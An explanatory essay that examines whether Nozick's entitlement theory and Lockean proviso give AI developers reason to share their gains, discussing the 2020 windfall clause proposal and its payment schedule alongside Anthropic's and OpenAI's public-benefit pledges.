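# The Lockean Proviso and the Windfall Clause: Does an Entitlement View Give AI Developers Reason to Share Their Gains?

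## What does an entitlement view say about who owns what?

Under the Lockean proviso, people may take things out of common use and keep them as private property, as long as others do not end up worse off as a result. The philosopher John Locke stated the idea in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), and Robert Nozick gave it its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In 2020, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) policy proposed the windfall clause, in which a company developing AI promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits.

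Philosophers have argued about the proviso for fifty years, but no published work seems to connect it with the windfall clause. If AI developers grow rich on something that used to be open to everyone, and other people are worse off because of it, then those people may have a claim on the developers even on the view of Robert Nozick, who rejected redistribution. A windfall clause might be one way to meet that claim. This argument has to be built from its parts, starting with Nozick's account of how people come to own things.

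### The three principles

Nozick gives that account in chapter 7 of the book, "Distributive Justice", a phrase he disliked. *Entitlement Theory* (2023), a guide to the chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, points out that the phrase is biased. It suggests that somebody is in charge of society's goods and hands them out, when people mostly have what they made, bought or received from someone else. Nozick prefers to speak of "holdings", meaning whatever a person has, and his entitlement theory consists of three principles about them.

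The principle of justice in acquisition covers how someone comes to own something nobody owned before. The principle of justice in transfer covers how a holding passes from one person to another, by sale, exchange or gift, and rules out theft and fraud. The principle of rectification covers what must happen when someone has broken either of the first two.

Rectification aside, you are entitled to a holding if and only if you got it by just acquisition or by just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. To learn whether a farmer owns a field, one traces it back through every sale and bequest to the first person who took it into ownership. If that first acquisition and every later transfer were just, the farmer owns the field, however much or little land the neighbours have. Nozick writes that "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," and compares this to logic,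 where valid inference from true premises can only lead to more truths. The just steps must actually have happened, though. A thief's victims could have given him their money, but that does not make the money his.

Nozick leaves the principles themselves mostly unspecified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that he calls each of them a "complicated truth" and does not try to formulate it. On acquisition, he starts from Locke, who argued that we own ourselves and therefore our labour, so we come to own an unowned thing by mixing our labour with it, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Nozick doubts that mixing labour with a thing makes it yours. He asks whether someone who pours their own can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice.

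Nozick keeps Locke's closing condition, however, and turns it into a limit on acquisition. Nobody gains a full and permanent title to an unowned thing if other people, who may no longer use it freely, are worse off as a result. This is Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso, and it also binds later owners.

A transfer of ownership takes more than the absence of wrongdoing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a critic of Nozick, imagined a rolling pin that accidentally rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, where the neighbour honestly mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin still belongs to its original owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Nozick never said the pin had changed owners, because a just step must be of a kind that conveys title, such as an informed and voluntary handover.

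Rectification is the least finished of the three principles, but it matters a good deal because so much property has theft, fraud or conquest in its past. Roughly, the aim is to move towards the holdings people would have had if the injustice had not occurred. At the end of the chapter, Nozick accepts that one cannot use his theory to condemn any particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that rectification could not justify it. So the theory gives conditions that the history of today's fortunes would have to meet for them to be just, but it does not establish that they meet them.

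### History, patterns and Wilt Chamberlain

Many rival theories use what Nozick calls end-state principles, under which whether a distribution is just depends only on the amounts people have now, not on how they got them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with three possible distributions of income among three people (the totals are added here).

| | A | B | C | Total |
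|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

A utilitarian who wants the largest total picks D2. An egalitarian picks D1. So does a follower of John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set out the leading rival view, because the worst-off person gets 9 there and less under the alternatives. But the distributions could have different histories. In D2, A might be B's slave and C the overseer. In D1, A might be partly free, with B and C exploiting A as they do in D2 for one week a month. In D3, A might be entirely free. This history surely bears on which distribution is just, and it can't be learned from the numbers alone.

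Patterned principles escape this objection. They tie people's shares to some feature of them, such as moral desert or effort, and effort is a fact about the past. But they still require holdings to fit a formula, which an entitlement theory does not. People earn wages, win bets, inherit, find things or receive gifts from admirers, and Nozick sees no reason to expect what they end up holding to fit one pattern.

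Nozick's most famous argument against patterns concerns Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time. It starts from whatever distribution you think is perfectly just. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone has an equal share. Chamberlain agrees to play in return for 25 cents from each spectator. Over the season a million people willingly pay, and he collects $250,000. If each fan came once, each is 25 cents poorer, and Chamberlain now has $250,000.25 more than any one of them.

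The distribution is no longer equal, but it is hard to say who did anything wrong. The fans were entitled to their money, and Nozick asks what that entitlement amounted to if it did not include giving a quarter to Chamberlain. People who stayed at home still have what they had before, so it is unclear how a deal between others could give them a claim on his earnings. A government that wanted the equal pattern back would have to take the money away or forbid the payments, and then step in again the next time people traded.

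The philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, thinks the complaint about constant interference is weaker than it looks. A rule that everyone must have enough to subsist on would not need frequent large adjustments in a moderately rich society where people began with just shares. The point about entitlement is harder to answer, but it is also limited, because fans can pass on only the rights they have. Vallentyne imagines a society where all property is held on the condition that anything a person has above 150 per cent of the average share belongs to the king. The fans pay Chamberlain freely and validly, but he must still give up the excess because he received only a conditional title.

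The king is less fanciful than he seems, because Nozick's theory contains a condition of its own, the proviso. An AI company that sells its services to willing customers is in much the same position as Chamberlain. Its customers' consent is a good answer to the complaint that its profits are too large, but not to the claim that part of what it holds came with conditions.

### Taxation, forced labour and the minimal state

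Nozick writes that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor" because taking the earnings of *n* hours' work is like making the worker spend *n* hours working for someone else's purposes. For someone who works forty hours a week and pays a quarter of their earnings in tax, *n* is ten. In a footnote, he leaves open whether such taxation is a kind of forced labor or only very like it. To the objection that nobody has to earn taxable income, Nozick answers that the state still uses the threat of force to limit the worker's options to paying the tax or living at bare subsistence.

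Nozick also argues from fairness between people with different tastes, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reprints. One man works extra hours because he wants things that cost money. Another has the same basic income but prefers his time off. Most of us would think it wrong to make the second man give up his leisure to serve the needy. Nozick asks why the state may then take the first man's goods for the same purpose.

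Nozick's main worry is that if others may decide what part of your work goes to which purposes, they become part-owners of you. He holds that this is so whether they tax wages or seize profits, so a compulsory levy on AI profits to fund a general redistribution would face the same objection. This passage contains the book's only use of the word "self-ownership". According to Vallentyne, Nozick is committed to at least full control self-ownership, which means that nobody may use your person without your consent and you need nobody's permission to use it yourself. Brennan and van der Vossen (2017), in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*, argue that commentators have the order backwards, and that Nozick arrives at self-ownership by rebutting the arguments for a larger state. The dispute makes little difference here, since on either reading the needs of others do not by themselves give anyone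 a right to your earnings.

Nozick's entitlement view rests on the idea that people are separate individuals. It can make sense for me to suffer at the dentist's now to avoid worse pain later, because both pains are mine. Nozick holds that one person's loss can't be justified in this way by another's gain, because no larger social being exists to enjoy the benefit. Imposing the loss anyway uses one person for the sake of another. Rights therefore limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever good might come of violating them, though he leaves undecided whether they would give way to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". He concludes that only a minimal state is justified, one that protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts.

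Even this state provides some people with protection that they do not fully pay for, which looks like redistribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick thinks it is not, because the state stops these people from enforcing their rights in their own way, and the free or subsidised protection compensates them for that disadvantage. A transfer that would be illegitimate as help for the needy can thus be obligatory as compensation for a burden imposed on them. Any argument for sharing AI profits that Nozick could accept as a matter of justice will have to appeal to compensation.

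Nozick later softened some of this, but the theory that matters here is the 1974 version. Salsman reports that Nozick came to endorse inheritance taxes, though in a 2001 interview Nozick called the rumours of his break with libertarianism "much exaggerated".

### What people owe and what they may give

Nozick objects to forcing people to help others, but not to any voluntary way of helping, so his view doesn't imply that the rich should keep their money. A gift is an ordinary form of just transfer, and anyone who owns something outright may give all of it to anybody willing to accept it, for any reason.

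Nozick also denies that all moral obligations may be enforced. Early in the book, he writes that the state's basic power to coerce gets its legitimacy from the moral prohibitions that people may enforce. Vallentyne gives an example of an obligation that isn't enforceable. Suppose I owe it to my mother to come to her birthday party. I do wrong if I stay away, but neither she nor anyone else may force me to go. On the reading Vallentyne prefers, Nozick's theory of justice deliberately covers only a small part of morality, the duties that we owe to particular people and that they, or others on their behalf, may enforce.

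A payment from a rich AI developer to the rest of the world could therefore be one of three things. It might be a duty of justice, which others may compel the developer to fulfill. It might be a duty like the one to my mother, which the developer would be wrong to neglect but which nobody may enforce. Or it might be supererogatory, meaning good to do but not owed to anyone. The proviso matters here because it is a principle of justice. If a developer has taken something from common use and left others worse off, it owes them compensation, which they may compel it to pay. If it has not, the payment is a gift that it may withhold, unless it has signed a contract to pay, since enforcing contracts is one of the few functions of Nozick's state.

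## What would a windfall clause commit an AI developer to, and who has pledged what?

A windfall clause is a contract of this kind, and a company that signs one owes the money whether or not the proviso would have required it to pay. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) say that firms should sign before any of them has a serious prospect of earning windfall profits. At that stage the promise costs a firm little in expectation, because it will probably never have to pay.

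### Who signs and who receives

Anyone who builds or uses AI that could earn a windfall, or is trying to build or use it, can sign a windfall clause. In principle that includes countries, universities and groups of researchers. The 2020 report focuses on private companies because they lead AI development and because their directors have legal duties to shareholders that complicate giving money away.

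The other party to the contract is the distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. As a party, it can demand payment. In Nozick's terms, the company has voluntarily given the distributor a right to part of its future holdings. The people the money is meant to help would have no such right unless the contract gave them one.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the distributor's design mostly open. They want it to spend money effectively, be accountable for its decisions, be seen as legitimate by the people it serves, and be acceptable to the firms. These aims can conflict, since the report suggests both that the public might elect some of the decision-makers and that the firms might have some say over spending. The report treats worldwide distribution as the sensible default, but does not settle whether to give the same amount to every country, the same amount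 to every person, or more to poorer countries.

### The windfall function

The windfall function determines how much a signatory owes. The 2020 report's illustrative version divides a company's annual profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The result falls into one of four brackets. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

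| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits in the bracket | Owed on profits of 2% of GWP | Owed on profits of $5 trillion in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing | nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% of GWP | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none in this bracket | none in this bracket |
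| Total | | 0.209% of GWP | $488.12 billion |

The last two columns are the report's own examples. In the first, a company makes profits equal to 2 per cent of GWP. It pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of GWP, 1 per cent on those between 0.1 and 1 per cent of GWP, and 20 per cent on the rest. The total is 0.209 per cent of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. The second uses a forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that GWP in 2060 will be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A company earning $5 trillion that year, or 1.9 per cent of GWP, would pay $488.12 billion and keep just over $4.5 trillion before tax. The report chose the $5 trillion figure for convenience, not as a prediction.

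These payments are lower than the bracket rates may suggest. A company that earned exactly 1 per cent of GWP, the point at which profits start to count as a windfall in the report, would owe only 0.9 per cent of its profits. One that earned 10 per cent of GWP would owe about 18 per cent. According to the report, it is hard to imagine any firm earning that much, since at a profit margin of 20 per cent it would need half of all the revenue in the world.

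The schedule measures profits against GWP so that economic growth does not turn ordinary profits into a "windfall". The rates are marginal, so a company keeps part of every extra dollar it earns. The 1 per cent bracket makes signatories start paying long before the sums are large, which tests the payment process and makes it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The 20 per cent rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate, so a company with windfall profits would in effect face a second layer of taxation.

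The report also lists alternatives. A clause could depend on a company's market value, which is harder to lower on purpose without upsetting shareholders, though the company might then have to pay in a year without profits. The company could instead hand over shares when its profits or market value passed a set level. It could also cap the payout on each share and give away the rest, as OpenAI did at the time for its early investors.

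### Which companies would owe money now?

When the report came out, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits reached the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent of gross world product and would have owed nothing.

This is no longer true. The International Monetary Fund put GWP at about $117 trillion in 2025, so the second bracket began at about $117 billion of profit. Apple reported roughly $133 billion in profit before tax for its 2025 financial year. If Apple had signed, it would have owed 1 per cent of the $16 billion above the threshold, or about $160 million. Alphabet, which owns Google and is a leading AI developer, earned about $132 billion in 2025 even after tax, so it would have owed at least $150 million. These are small amounts for companies of this size. The 20 per cent rate would have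 started at about $1.17 trillion, nearly nine times Apple's profit.

The specialised AI companies are much further from owing anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $1.8 billion of profit in the quarter, or about $7.4 billion a year at the same rate. This is 0.006 per cent of 2025's GWP, and Anthropic would have to earn roughly sixteen times as much before it had to pay. It might not take long to get there, as its revenue grew 45 per cent that quarter.

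Anthropic's accounts also show why profit can be an awkward trigger. They record a loss of about $80 billion, although cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the company's rising share value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors had in effect already converted into shares. A clause that used the report's definition of profit, income before income taxes, would need a rule for such cases, or a company could count as unprofitable because its shares had risen in value.

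### Three kinds of reason to share

The 2020 report offers many reasons for a windfall clause, and most concern compensating people who lose work, reducing inequality or doing as much good as possible. This grouping is a reconstruction, made because an entitlement view treats each kind of reason differently. The report's own case doesn't depend on it, since all its reasons favour the same policy.

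The case for compensation starts with the possible loss of jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues report a strong consensus among AI researchers that machines could in principle do most, if not all, human work. Earlier technologies destroyed some jobs but created new uses for human labour. If AI can do the new jobs too, many people might become unemployable through no fault of their own, even if they were willing to retrain. Poor countries might also lose the chance to grow rich by offering cheap labour to manufacturers. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that any of this will happen. They think a nontrivial probability is enough to justify the clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance" that would pay out only if the windfall arrived.

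On an entitlement view, this is the most promising of the three, but "compensation" can mislead. An insurer pays for losses it need not have caused. For Nozick, the payer must have caused the loss, and even that is not always enough. A worker who loses a job because customers prefer a cheaper service has suffered a real loss, but Nozick would not usually say that anyone had wronged them. The report's reasoning would have to rely on the proviso to become a claim of justice.

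One remark in the shorter paper comes closer to what Nozick would need. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a future in which a few firms take the whole windfall is undesirable partly because humanity will have borne the risks of innovation. This complaint is about what developers do to other people, and it would stand even if everyone kept their job, but the paper does not develop it.

The second group of reasons concerns inequality. If AI replaces workers, more of a company's income goes to its owners, and ownership is already highly concentrated. A few firms might also come to dominate the AI industry, partly because data gathered for one task can help with others, which favors companies that do many things at once. The report notes that some people think extreme inequality is bad in itself, and that it could lead to unrest and could give a small group of shareholders lasting power over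 culture and politics.

The claim that inequality is bad in itself has no force within Nozick's theory, because it judges a distribution by its shape, and the Chamberlain example is an argument against doing so. The worries about unrest and power are instead about what rich or angry people might do. Nozick could agree that these dangers are serious and that a prudent company should try to reduce them, but he would still deny that they entitle anyone to the company's profits.

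The last group of reasons is about doing good. A dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from shareholders to the poor should raise total welfare. O'Keefe and colleagues add that some charitable projects achieve far more than others, and that failing to pick good ones would waste a rare opportunity. They think the best charities tend to do more good than taxation, since taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. On an entitlement view, these reasons make paying good but not obligatory.

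A fund meant to compensate people may also have different recipients from one meant to do the most good. If AI put translators in rich countries out of work, the first would pay the translators, while the second might buy malaria nets. The report mentions both aims and leaves the choice between them to later discussion.

Companies have self-interested reasons to sign. According to the report, a clause would win goodwill from customers and help with hiring. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. A clause might also make governments less inclined to tax a company heavily or seize it, especially abroad, where the local population would gain from its success. And a binding promise is harder to dismiss than a list of ethical principles, which critics had begun to call "ethics washing".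 Nozick's theory also allows a company to sign in exchange for these benefits.

In the shorter paper, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They favor the clause because it requires only the agreement of individual firms, not of political majorities, and can send money across borders. A follower of Nozick would also prefer the clause, but because the company consents to it.

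### What Anthropic has pledged

No large AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause on the 2020 model. Several have made promises that share some of its features, and the most detailed comes from Anthropic. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that the company's value rises above a set baseline.

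This resembles the report's option of paying in shares, but unlike the illustrative windfall function, it does not depend on profits. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to a headline on its website (Anthropic 2026), and 5 per cent of that is about $48 billion. Under the windfall function, a company would owe that much for a single year only if it made about $1.36 trillion in profit, based on 2025 GWP. The comparison is inexact, because the clause would require payments every year, while the fund receives a block of shares whose value may fall. But the fund would hold valuable shares even while Anthropic would owe nothing under the clause.

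As with the brackets, the fund's share of the company could grow with the company's success, but the wording allows two readings of how fast. Suppose Anthropic became worth ten times the baseline. If each step is half of the baseline value, the company would have passed 18 steps, and the fund could hold up to 41 per cent of the shares. If each step is a 50 per cent rise on the step before, the company would have passed only five, and the fund could hold up to 15 per cent. Both figures are ceilings, because the board can decline to add anything.

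The 2020 design also has the company make its promise to a separate distributor, whereas Anthropic's fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people. The announcement rules out lobbying and political donations. A week later, recipients and governance were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Anthropic's ownership of the recipient would be a large departure from a contract with an independent distributor, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company could insist on payment.

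The announcement relies mainly on the first of the three kinds of reason. As an example of what the fund might address, Anthropic cites the labour market, saying AI could create enormous value and also cause instability for many workers. It had already committed $200 million to studying and tackling the problem and thought bolder approaches might be necessary. It describes this as pursuing its mission and does not say it owes workers anything.

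EconoTimes reported on 26 October that stockholder approval was still pending, and no report of a vote seems to have appeared by early December. Some coverage doesn't mention that the plan needs this approval. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article of 16 November, says that the company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock. Until stockholders approve the plan, it is better to call it a proposal.

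Anthropic has meanwhile gone public. It closed its share offering on 20 November at $83 a share, so its stockholders now include ordinary investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, a company formed by the seven co-founders was to receive 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. If the fund comes to such a vote, the founders can approve it without other stockholders' support.

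Later additions to the fund depend on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. But Ortutay reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directly. It nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority if they disagreed with the directors.

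Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It says its directors must therefore weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure gives them more freedom to share profits than directors of an ordinary company have, but it doesn't require them to share a particular amount. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

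The founders have separately promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Their promise, pledges by employees and the proposed fund would together commit roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The earlier personal pledges therefore account for about three-quarters of the total. Nozick would consider them ordinary gifts, and they bind no other stockholder, whereas a windfall clause would reduce what every owner of the company received.

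### OpenAI's foundation and its wealth-fund proposal

A charity already owns part of OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new for-profit company, a stake OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. It said it would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI.

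The foundation is in a stronger position than a distributor waiting for a windfall, because it already owns its shares, whatever the company earns, and appoints the company's board. It is also much closer to the company than an independent distributor would be. From an entitlement point of view, the stake is hardly a gift from OpenAI's investors. The nonprofit predated them and had controlled the business from the start, and it took the shares in place of its earlier claim to everything above the cap on investors' returns. The foundation can use the shares as it chooses, within the limits of its charitable purpose. Health research is a reasonable way to do good, but it is not aimed specifically at people who lose work to AI.

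In April 2026 OpenAI also put forward a policy idea, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. They would not need to own shares or prove that AI had harmed them to receive money. Unlike the 2020 clause, which would by default benefit the whole world, the fund would benefit the citizens of one country.

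The proposal did not commit OpenAI to paying anything. It left governments and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first money would come from, which is the important question for an entitlement view. If companies donated shares, the fund would be a large act of charity. If the government taxed companies to fill it, Nozick's objection to redistribution would apply, unless the companies already owed the money.

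## What exactly does Nozick's proviso forbid?

On Nozick's view, the proviso determines whether a company already owes other people money. He works it out in about nine pages of chapter 7 and introduces it as "an additional bit of complexity" in his theory. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, finds that remark startling and thinks the proviso is arguably the most important part of the theory. Buying and selling only pass on titles that already exist, and everything people own was once unowned or came from something that was. If the first owners had no right to take what they took, later sales can't make the titles valid.

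### The regress

When someone appropriates a thing, everyone else loses the liberty to use it without permission. Nozick points out that this need not leave them worse off. If I appropriate a grain of sand from Coney Island, you may no longer do as you like with that grain, but there are plenty of others. I might also use it in a way that benefits you enough to make up for your loss.

Nozick reads Locke's demand for "enough, and as good" as a way to ensure that nobody's situation gets worse. People often say that there was once enough for everyone but that there no longer is. Nozick describes an argument that this position is unstable, because if the condition fails now, it can never have allowed anyone to gain permanent property. The argument runs backwards:

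1. Z is the first person who does not find enough, and as good, left to appropriate.
2. Y, the last person to appropriate, caused this and so worsened Z's situation. Y's appropriation therefore breached the condition.
3. X appropriated just before Y. Since Y could not then appropriate without wronging Z, it was X who ended permissible appropriation. This worsened Y's situation, so X breached the condition too.
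4. W did the same to X, and so on back to A, the first person to appropriate anything.

If this is right, no one has ever justly acquired permanent property, and an entitlement theory has no just titles to start from.

### Losing the chance to own and losing the use

Nozick replies that the argument moves too quickly, because appropriation can make people worse off in two ways. They may lose the chance to improve their situation by appropriating something themselves, or they may lose the free use of something that was previously unowned. A stringent proviso would protect people against both losses, though a gain elsewhere could make up for the lost chance to appropriate. A weaker proviso would protect them only against the loss of free use.

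The regress depends on the stringent version. Suppose villagers graze their animals on ten common fields and enclose them one at a time (the example is not Nozick's). Latecomers lose the chance to own a field, but they can still graze their animals on any that remain open. Enclosing the tenth field may breach even the weaker proviso, since Z then has nowhere to graze. But whoever enclosed the ninth field left another open, so Z's loss gives nobody a complaint about that enclosure, and the regress stops after one step.

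The chain may not stop so neatly, as Nozick admits that the remaining common land could become crowded and inconvenient. The person who enclosed the ninth field, or even the eighth, might then have made others worse off. But the chain no longer runs automatically back to the first field.

Nozick gives little argument for preferring the weaker version. He thinks one can argue that nobody has a legitimate complaint if an appropriation satisfies it, but he concedes that this is less clear than under the stringent version, which may be what Locke intended. He then assumes that any adequate theory of acquisition will contain something like the weaker version. Anyone who cares about the chance to become an owner, not just about access to things, could reasonably object here.

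### A test for each person

Even the weaker proviso looks hard to satisfy now that private owners hold most useful things. Nozick therefore asks whether a system of permanent private property makes people worse off if they arrive too late to appropriate anything. He lists some familiar benefits. Resources tend to go to people who can use them productively, and people with new ideas don't have to persuade a single authority to try them. Some owners save resources to sell later, and unpopular people have more than one possible employer. Latecomers share in these benefits, which may outweigh their loss of free access.

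Nozick says that this is not a utilitarian justification of property. The proviso applies to each person separately, as *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, an article in the *European Journal of Political Theory*, emphasises. If private property made a hundred people much richer but left one person poorer than they would have been without it, total wealth would rise, but that person would still have a complaint.

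According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proviso concerns whether a person's welfare is lower on balance, not how much raw material remains for them. Judging this requires a baseline for comparison, and Nozick says that choosing one needs more investigation than he can give it. His critics have since proposed several baselines, some of which would make the proviso much harder to satisfy.

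The proviso also covers only losses that come from no longer being free to use what someone appropriated. Nozick says your loss does not count if I appropriate materials, make the same goods as you and take some of your customers. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* gives an example from the philosopher Joachim Wündisch, in which two companies sell timber at a high price until a third person claims a forest and starts selling more cheaply. The first two companies are worse off, but it would be strange to say that the newcomer owed them compensation.

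### The compensation clause

Nozick says that someone whose appropriation would otherwise breach the proviso may still go ahead if they compensate others so that nobody ends up worse off. This clause matters most for sharing AI profits, because a developer that would breach the proviso by keeping all its gains could comply by paying some of them out.

The proviso doesn't require the consent of the people an appropriation affects. An owner can refuse to sell at any price, but people who have merely been using an unowned field can't veto its enclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only a "liability rule" protects their claim, meaning that others may override it if they pay for the loss. On its reading, owners whose holdings leave someone worse off may keep them but must pay compensation. This fits Nozick's text as long as they do pay. If they refuse, it is hard to see how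 they could keep a good title, since Nozick makes compensation a condition of having one.

Chapter 4 of the book, where Nozick discusses crossing people's boundaries without their consent, offers a way to work out the amount of compensation. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off than they would have been without either the act or the compensation. Nozick tentatively assumes that the person takes reasonable steps to limit the damage. Suppose an enclosure costs a herder $1,000 a year, but she could reduce the loss to $300 a year by moving her animals to another pasture. Under this rule the encloser owes her $300 a year, whether or not she moves them.

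Full compensation leaves all the remaining gain with the person who pays it. If the enclosed field brings its new owner an extra $10,000 a year and only the herder loses by it, the owner pays the herder $300 and keeps $9,700. In chapter 4, Nozick objects to letting people cross one another's boundaries on these terms. If a buyer would pay up to $10,000 and a seller would accept anything above $300, they could settle on any price in between. Nozick sees no reason why the buyer should always get the lowest possible price, and he calls the price they would have negotiated "market compensation".

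Yet the proviso requires only full compensation. Nozick does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the herder never owned the field, so she had no property to sell. If so, the debt depends on what others lost, not on what the appropriator earned, which fits poorly with a pledge that rises with profits.

Nozick uses a similar argument against the French socialist Charles Fourier, who held that civilisation had deprived people of the freedom to gather food, pasture animals and hunt. Fourier concluded that society should guarantee everyone a minimum in return. Nozick thinks this goes too far, because compensation is due only to those people, if any, for whom civilisation has been a net loss.

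It may not matter who compensates the people whom private property leaves worse off. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* describes a case in which Smith's and Jones's property together leave Adams worse off than he would be in a world without ownership, and compensating him would take £10,000. It might be fairest for Smith and Jones to pay £5,000 each, but Smith could pay it all, and so could an uninvolved stranger. If nobody pays, both holdings are unjust. This goes beyond Nozick's wording, which has the appropriator pay, but it fits the purpose of the proviso, since Adams is no longer worse off, whoever pays. On this view, a fund could repair a breach even if some of the companies responsible had never contributed to it.

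### The historical shadow

Nozick applies the proviso to purchases as well as to first appropriation. Otherwise, someone forbidden to appropriate all the world's drinkable water could evade the proviso by appropriating some and buying the rest from others who had acquired theirs legitimately. He adds that the proviso may also limit the prices an owner can charge for part of the supply.

Nozick doubts that anyone would manage to buy up a vital supply, because the price of what is left rises with each purchase. But a buyer might make secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each sells believing they can easily buy more from the others. Or a natural disaster might destroy everyone's supply except one person's. Neither case shows that the original appropriations were unjust. They violate the proviso only in combination with everything that happened later.

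Nozick says each title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. An owner may not transfer property into a combination of holdings that breaches the proviso, or use it, alone or in coordination with other owners, in a way that pushes others below their baseline. Several companies could therefore presumably breach the proviso together.

Nozick relies on the same idea for a puzzle about private roads. If private owners held every road and field, a rich enemy could buy all the land around you, and you would be unable to leave without trespassing, even if you had done nothing wrong and every sale was voluntary. Nozick does not want his theory to depend on helicopters being available to lift you out, so he leaves the case to the proviso, which therefore covers more than food and water.

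Vallentyne agrees that the proviso is a continuing limit and thinks other writers have often mistaken it for a single test at the time of appropriation. He considers a separate proviso on purchases redundant, since buyers receive only the title that the seller had, as Chamberlain does in his example of the king. With or without a separate proviso, nobody fully owns any external thing. But he notes that the proviso applies only to rights that people first acquired by appropriation. We do not appropriate our own bodies or abilities, so on his account the proviso does not limit what people may charge for their labour.

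Nozick denies that the proviso overrides property rights in an emergency. Someone who overrides a right still owes its holder something, such as an apology or payment for the damage. The owner of the last water hole has no such claim against a thirsty traveller, because his title never included the right to keep people away from it in those circumstances.

### Water holes, islands, drugs and patents

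Nozick's examples mostly depend on whether other people would have had the thing if the owner had not taken it. He borrows the first from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who imagined a traveller reaching the only water in a desert several miles ahead of the others and claiming all of it. Nozick says a person may not appropriate the only water hole and charge whatever he likes. Nor may he charge whatever he likes if he owns one of several water holes and the rest dry up through no fault of his.

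Nozick does not say what price would be acceptable. The owner must leave the others no worse off than their baseline, and no payment could compensate someone who died of thirst. Elsewhere in the book, he observes that a rule allowing an act only with compensation in effect forbids it when compensation is impossible. So the owner would at least have to let people drink on terms they could meet.

Nozick adds in a footnote that the case would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. He does not explain why. Presumably this water hole would otherwise have dried up too, so the travellers would have had no water even if nobody had owned it.

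Nozick says the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser. If nobody had owned the island, the castaway could have stayed there. Nozick does not say whether the owner must also feed the castaway.

His answer is different for a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and will sell it only on her own terms. People who can't afford it may die, but she has not breached the proviso, because they can obtain the same chemicals and the drug would not exist without her work. Nor does someone breach it by buying her entire supply. Nozick compares her to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. The surgeon eats to stay alive, but this does not give patients a claim to the operation, because there is plenty of food for everyone else.

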